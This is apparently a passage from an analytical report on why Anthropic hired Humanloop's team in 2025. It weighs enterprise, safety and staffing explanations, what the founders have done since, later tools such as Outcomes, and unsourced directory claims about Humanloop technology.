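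These tools covered roughly the first half of what Humanloop sold. The July 2024 release had no automatic scoring by code or by a second model, and no monitoring of live applications. An API product lead who wanted to add those features would have found few teams with more experience of them. This is the best argument for the enterprise explanation, and it does not depend on what Bellan wrote about timing.

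Her points about timing are less convincing. One is that Anthropic had just offered business customers a longer context window, which let Claude take in more text at once. This helps companies with long contracts or a lot of code, but it has little to do with Humanloop's work, and it soon became an ordinary feature. Willison (2026) reports that by March 2026 a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) was generally available at standard prices.

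The other is Anthropic's offer to the US government in the same week. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT Enterprise to executive branch agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic then offered Claude at the same price to all three branches. City AM adds that agencies could run Claude for Government through Amazon, Google or Palantir, which gave them more choice over where to keep their data than OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. Bellan is right that government buyers want testing, monitoring and compliance features. But Humanloop had emailed its customers about a sale some three weeks before OpenAI made its offer, so the hiring was probably not a response to that contest. Both the hiring and the government offer fit Anthropic's open effort to win more large customers. When it appointed Rahul Patil as chief technology officer that autumn, Anthropic said it had over 300,000 business customers and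 aimed to be the leading platform for enterprises.

### Safety, or simply engineers

"Safety" can mean two things here. For a Humanloop customer, an unsafe application was one that promised a refund it shouldn't have or gave a patient bad advice. Safety researchers at Anthropic also study whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon. Both kinds of work need test cases, a reliable way to grade the answers and a record of what the model did. An engineer who had built graders for customer support could help build them for dangerous behaviour, although someone else would have to know which behaviour to look for.

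Habib's talk of safety had a precedent in an earlier version of Humanloop's website, which gave the company's mission as "safe and rapid implementation of AI across the economy". That mission is to get businesses using AI, with safety as a condition, so it fits the enterprise explanation better than an interest in research on dangerous models. Bellan thought the hiring was also "on brand" for a company that calls itself safety-first, and gave performance measurement, guardrails and bias mitigation as examples, all of which a business might buy. If Anthropic had a safety motive, it was probably to make its products safer in ways that also made them easier to sell. Abrams's sentence, which mentions safety and usefulness together, reads naturally that way.

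Anthropic also wanted more than 100 new people in Europe, according to Tech.co, which cites Sifted, and was offering salaries of up to £340,000 in London. Its rivals were expanding in Europe too. OpenAI had announced plans for a Munich office, and Google was opening one in London for 4,000 people. Tech.co says that European specialists cost significantly less than those in Silicon Valley. Hiring 13 to 15 people from Humanloop would have been a useful start on that target, and a group who had worked together for years could start faster than 15 strangers.

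However, some of the team were not in London. Stackforce, a profile site that appears to copy people's online CVs, lists Habib in San Francisco in its entry *Raza Habib*, and Y Combinator lists Humanloop there too. A shortage of engineers also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose this startup out of the many in London that work with language models.

Anthropic could have wanted Habib and Hayes, who both had doctorates in machine learning, to do research, without any particular plans for their knowledge of prompt management. It later hired another person from business software for quite different work. The Next Web's *Workday's CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role* reports that Peter Bailis left Workday, which sells personnel and finance software to large companies, to work at Anthropic on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results.

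### What the founders have done at Anthropic

The team's work after August 2025 would be the most useful evidence, but very little of it is public. Habib's title, Member of Technical Staff, is almost no evidence of what Habib works on, because Anthropic's *Join the team* says that all research and engineering hires share it. Senior product managers use it too. Angela Jiang is listed as a Member of Technical Staff in the programme for Anthropic's *Opening keynote* (2026) in San Francisco on 6 May, and as Head of Product for the Claude Platform in the programme for a London event two weeks later.

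AI Engineer's profile of Habib calls him an "AI researcher" at Anthropic. This is slight evidence that he has a research job, but the profile may be describing his career in general, and most of it is about Humanloop. The one talk it lists is *Real ROI* (2024), which he gave while still running the company. There is even less about Hayes and Burgess. None of the three appears to have given a public talk or published a paper about their work at Anthropic.

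Humanloop's founders do not seem to run Anthropic's developer platform. In *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, an interview by Anthropic investor Sequoia Capital, the host introduces the two as the people responsible for it. Lesse and Jiang also spoke in the opening session of *Code with Claude London* (2026), Anthropic's developer conference in the city where Humanloop began, and no Humanloop founder was on stage with them. The founders could still be working on the platform in less visible jobs, as most of its engineers do.

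The clearest sign of the team in Anthropic's product work is a marketing job. According to Stackforce's *Conor Kelly*, Kelly worked on growth at Humanloop for two years, then joined Anthropic in July 2025 to do product marketing for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that two Anthropic employees had created before he arrived, and it connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Developers and businesses use it, so his job fits the enterprise explanation. His start date, if correct, also means that staff began moving weeks before Anthropic confirmed the hiring. But he is only one recruit, and a marketing specialist would be unlikely to go into research, whatever Anthropic wanted the engineers for.

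### The tools Anthropic released afterwards

The console's testing tool changed little at first. Anthropic's *Accessing the Evaluate Feature*, as it stood in October 2025, describes much the same functions as the July 2024 announcement, though two months is too short to expect much from new staff. Later that year, in AI Engineer's *Evolving Claude APIs for Agents* (2025), Lesse set out what a platform for AI agents needed. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with some independence. Her three main subjects, which did not include evaluation, were controlling the model's abilities, managing what it keeps in its context, and giving it a secure computer to work on.

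It was more prominent by May 2026, when Anthropic presented new tools at its San Francisco conference, covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026). One was Managed Agents, a hosted service for long tasks. AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026) explains that the service keeps a session's history separate from the process that runs the agent, so if the process crashes, another can read the history and continue.

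Outcomes, a feature from the same conference, is the closest to Humanloop's old product. The developer writes a rubric that describes a good result. When the agent finishes, a separate grader with its own context window checks the result against the rubric and sends it back for revision until it passes. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised success on the hardest tasks in the company's internal tests by up to 10 percentage points. Developers can also use the console to trace what happened.

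Suppose the online shop from earlier asks an agent to draft a refund policy. The shop's rubric might require a time limit, a rule for gift cards and no promise that goes beyond the law. If the first draft leaves out gift cards, the grader in Outcomes returns it, and the agent adds the rule as part of the same task, before anyone at the shop reads the draft. In Humanloop, a model acting as judge would have caught the same fault, but it would have recorded a low score for a person to act on.

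Former Humanloop staff would have been well suited to build both the grader and the tracing, but Anthropic does not appear to have credited them with either, and the resemblance alone does not show that they built them. Anthropic was teaching developers to use a model as a judge more than a year before the hiring, and it would have needed some way to check long agent tasks even without Humanloop.

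The enterprise explanation is still the most likely of the three. It explains why Anthropic chose this particular team, and the general need for engineers probably made Anthropic more willing to hire nearly everyone on it. But the evidence for the enterprise explanation comes from what the recruits did before August 2025, and their known work since then adds almost nothing.

### Whether Humanloop's technology runs the console

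Some online software directories claim, almost certainly falsely, that Anthropic built Humanloop's technology into its console. AI Tools Atlas' *What's New in Humanloop (2026)* (2026) states that the technology "now powers the Workbench and Evaluations tabs", and YesPress says that Humanloop's "product DNA" went into those two tabs. Neither gives a source.

The main problem with this claim is the timing. Anthropic released the evaluation tool 13 months before it hired the team, and the redesigned console with its Workbench five months before. The claim also conflicts with Anthropic's statement that it bought no intellectual property. Anthropic could in theory have licensed the code, but then it would have been natural to offer customers a way to move their prompts into the console. Humanloop only told them to export their data.

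The directories are unreliable in other ways. AI Tools Atlas says, again without a source, that the founders hold leadership roles and that Duolingo, Gusto and Vanta switched to Anthropic's own tools. The same page says that Humanloop is "actively developing new features". A third directory, the Sig.ai brand database, says that Anthropic acquired both the team and the technology, and dates this to 2024. Former Humanloop engineers may well have worked on the console since they arrived, but that wouldn't mean it runs on Humanloop's software.

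### Ode and the buying of enterprise expertise

In 2026 Anthropic began to buy enterprise expertise on a larger scale through Ode, a separate $1.5 billion company it set up with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode sends small teams of engineers into large companies to find uses for AI and build the systems. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* that Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a consultancy it acquired in May 2026, and that it bought another, Casper Studios, in August. Before it bought Casper Studios, Ode had roughly 100 engineers, more than half of them former startup founders.

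Like Anthropic when it hired Humanloop's team, Ode brought in people who already knew how to make language models work inside a business. *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) reports that Fractional's founders took charge of the new company. But Ode bought whole companies and wanted their consulting work to continue, whereas Humanloop's product closed. Humanloop's team had also built software for customers to use themselves, while Ode sells services to individual clients.

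Millward notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business have also invested in teams of engineers who work inside customers' companies. So Ode may reflect an industry-wide change in 2026 more than any plan Anthropic had when it hired Humanloop's team, nine months before the first of these purchases.
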